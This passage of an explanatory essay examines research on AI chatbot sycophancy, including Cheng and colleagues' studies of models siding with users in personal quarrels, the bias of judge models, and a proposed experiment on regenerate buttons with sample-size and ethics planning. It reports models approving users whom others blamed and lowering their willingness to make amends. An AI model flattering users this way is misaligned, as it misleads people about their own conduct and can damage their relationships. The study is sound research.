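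The human baseline for the Reddit conflicts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the top comment blamed the writer. An individual reader might well have sided with some of the writers. The researchers report that their findings hold with other baselines, including judgements by online crowdworkers.

The answer format also affects the rate. The models averaged 51% on these posts when they could reply only with a verdict, and 56% when Cheng and colleagues let them write freely and had GPT-4o classify the replies.

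GPT-4o was also one of the 11 models tested, so it helped label its own replies. Two trained students labelled a sample of replies to check GPT-4o's labels. The students agreed with each other on 84.4% of the explicit cases (kappa 0.67), and their kappas with GPT-4o were 0.70 and 0.86. With all four categories, the students agreed only 49% of the time (kappa 0.31). The labels are therefore fairly reliable for open approval but weak for the gentle, noncommittal replies that an upset person may take as support.

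A judge model may miss sycophancy in another model's replies if both favor the same kinds of answers. If half of a model's replies are sycophantic and the judge misses three in ten of those, the measured rate is 35%. If the judge misses only one in ten from another company's equally sycophantic model, that model wrongly appears more sycophantic, at 45%. Morabito and colleagues found some sign of uneven judging when they used GPT-5 to score people's finished work. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.48 for work produced with Claude models but only 0.18 for work produced with GPT models. It also scored the GPT work more generously relative to the human raters, though this difference could be due to chance. The work consisted of pictures, letters and jokes, so the results don't show how GPT-5 would judge flattery, but they are a good reason to have people check a sample from every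 model.

### How researchers measure changes in people

An approving answer could comfort the woman, change her opinion or affect what she does about her sister. The table compares ways to measure these effects.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated validation | Whether she felt understood or supported | Whether her beliefs changed |
| Attitude extremity | How far her position is from neutral | A change from one side to the other |
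| Certainty | How sure she is of her position | Whether she has good reason to be surer |
| Feeling in the right | How she judges her own behaviour | Whether that judgement is fair |
| Willingness to repair | What she thinks she should do | What she does |

Studies usually measure attitude extremity as the distance between a rating and the middle of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, moving from 5 to 6 raises extremity from 1 to 2, but moving from 3 to 5 leaves it at 1, even though the person has changed sides. Researchers therefore need the original ratings as well. They should also measure certainty separately, because a person can hold a moderate view with great confidence.

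Ratings of the chatbot are poor substitutes for any of these measures. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their impressions of it changed, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two scales. The quality of their work did not predict this change. A person who expects comfort may therefore give a sound but critical answer a low rating that reflects her disappointment more than the quality of the advice.

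Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to repair a relationship by averaging participants' ratings of three statements: that they should apologise, that they should do something to make things better, and that they should change "certain aspects" of themselves "so that this would not happen again". The answers were consistent enough to combine, but the third statement concerns self-criticism as much as repair. A low score also indicates harm only if the person has something to put right, and nobody had established that for the real conflicts.

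The team took these ratings only after the chat. Because people were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to attribute the difference between the groups to the chatbots, but the ratings can't show how much any individual changed. Rathje and colleagues could measure individual change in their experiments on political attitudes because they tested people before and after the chat. The first test may itself limit change, though, since people who have just written down an opinion may be reluctant to abandon it.

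Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. The letters in which people apologised or admitted fault are closer to behaviour than a rating is, but participants wrote them to a character in an imagined conflict and didn't have to send them. The instructions also asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong. Researchers could get stronger evidence by asking the woman a week later whether she had rung her sister and how the call had gone.

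The week's delay would also help researchers tell a passing mood from a lasting change of mind. Measures taken immediately after a short chat can't do this, or show whether small effects accumulate over months.

### What coded posts and interviews can establish

Researchers who sort forum posts into categories can show that some people use chatbots in a particular way and how they describe it. The Character.AI posts discussed earlier show that some users swipe to fix continuity errors, which a click log couldn't have shown. But the posts may not be typical, even if coders agree on how to categorize them.

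Self-selection can make online posts a badly distorted guide to why people regenerate answers. Suppose 10% of the people who regenerate answers do so for approval, and the rest do so to fix errors. If 1 in 100 of the approval-seekers posts about it and 1 in 1,000 of the others does, approval-seekers will write about 53% of the posts. If annoyed error-fixers are more likely to post than approval-seekers, the posts will understate the share of people who seek approval.

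Omissions from people's accounts are also hard to interpret. In written reflections collected by Cheng and colleagues, 7% of participants in the agreeable group and 8% in the critical group called their chatbot objective or unbiased. The researchers caution that others may have thought so without mentioning it. Similarly, few people will volunteer that they regenerated an answer because it hurt their feelings, so even a large collection of posts could miss the motive that matters most to critics.

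### An experiment that would separate the two views

Existing experiments on agreement varied the chatbot's answers but not the user's controls. Chien and colleagues varied a control, but it only unblocked filtered replies. To test the dispute directly, researchers would have to vary both the regenerate button and the model's sycophancy in the same experiment, using conversations about real quarrels.

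They would randomly assign each person to one of six groups:

| Model | No button | Regenerate button | Yoked control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sycophantic | Keeps the first reply | Can replace replies | Gets replies matched to a partner's choices |
| More sycophantic | Keeps the first reply | Can replace replies | Gets replies matched to a partner's choices |

The yoked control separates the effect of choosing an answer from the effect of reading it. Suppose people without a button rate how right they were at 5.0 on average, yoked participants at 5.3 and people with the button at 5.4. The button's total effect is 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from the different answers and 0.1 from having chosen them. If critics are right that choosing an answer makes it more convincing, the effect of choosing should be clearly above zero.

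Yoking is simple when everyone reads about the same imagined conflict, because the yoked participant can see exactly the replies her partner saw. When participants chat about their own lives, her partner's replies would not fit her situation. The software could instead generate several answers to her message and show one with the same verdict as the reply her partner kept. It should also show her matching versions of the replies her partner rejected, since reading criticism and then approval may affect her differently from reading approval alone. The match would be imperfect, and she might receive a second reply when she was happy with the first.

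The researchers would need to choose two models that differ in sycophancy but whose answers still vary from one try to the next. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, allowing up to four raises the chance of an approving answer by about 46 percentage points when p, the chance on each try, is 0.3, but by only 10 when p is 0.9 and 6 when p is 0.02. An experiment with one extremely flattering model and one extremely frank model could therefore find almost no effect of the button, because neither gave users much to choose from. Before picking the models, researchers should draw repeated answers from the candidates to the kinds of conflicts they plan to use.

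Before the chat, participants would rate their position and certainty, and say whether they wanted support or a frank opinion. Critics would expect people with the button to end up with more approving answers, feel more in the right and become less willing to make amends. Defenders would expect people to use the button mostly on errors and poor style, with little effect on those ratings. They might also expect people who asked for frankness to use it to avoid the more sycophantic model's flattery. If people with the button felt more in control but got no better at obtaining the answers they said they wanted, the result would not fully support either view.

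### How many people it would need

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size at the 5% significance level. For two equal groups that differ by d standard deviations, the number needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 390 people per group, enough to compare people with and without the button on one model.

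Testing whether the button's effect depends on the model takes more people. This is an interaction, calculated as

interaction = (button − no button, more sycophantic model) − (button − no button, less sycophantic model)

The interaction estimate combines the errors of four averages instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 785 people per cell, or 3,140 in the four main cells. Adding two yoked groups of the same size brings the total to 4,710. If the button had an effect of 0.2 with one model and 0.1 with the other, the interaction would be 0.1, and each cell would need about 3,140 people.

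Even an effect of 0.2 standard deviations may be optimistic for some outcomes. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, talking to an approving chatbot instead of a critical one changed how right people felt by about 0.63 standard deviations and their willingness to repair by about 0.26, judging from the confidence intervals. A button that raised the share of approving answers by 46 percentage points might produce a little less than half of those effects, or about 0.29 and 0.12. Detecting an effect of 0.12 would take about 1,090 people per group.

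Many people would also never press the button. If 30% did, and it changed their ratings by 0.2, the group's average would change by only 0.06, which takes about 4,360 people per group to detect. Analysing only the people who pressed it would bring back self-selection, because they might be angrier or more sceptical to begin with. Researchers could give everyone a critical first reply so that more people have a reason to press the button, but the study would then no longer show how often people have that reason in ordinary use.

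Measuring beliefs before the chat reduces the number of participants an experiment needs. If ratings before and after the chat correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first rating cuts the required sample by 36%, from 785 to about 500 per cell. A study lasting a month would have to recruit extra people to allow for dropouts.

### Ethical limits

An experiment like this would deliberately expose some people to flattering advice about their own relationships. Cheng and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing fairly low-stakes conflicts and excluding people who couldn't recall a similar one. Afterwards, they told participants whether their chatbot had been set to agree or disagree, and that its stance was not a real judgement of them. The new experiment should do the same. It should also warn people before the chat not to send anything the chatbot writes until they have read this explanation.

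In a month-long study, debriefing participants at the end may be too late. By then, a participant might have ended contact with her sister, who never agreed to take part. Researchers would need to check regularly for distress, set rules for stopping early and give participants a way to reach a human counsellor. They should also avoid making the more sycophantic model more flattering than products people already use.

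No ethics board should let researchers randomly assign flattering chatbots to people who are suicidal or have delusions. Safer studies of these groups would use donated conversation records or test changes intended to make a chatbot less sycophantic. Records can't establish cause as securely as a randomised experiment, so the evidence will probably remain weakest for these groups, who face the greatest danger.
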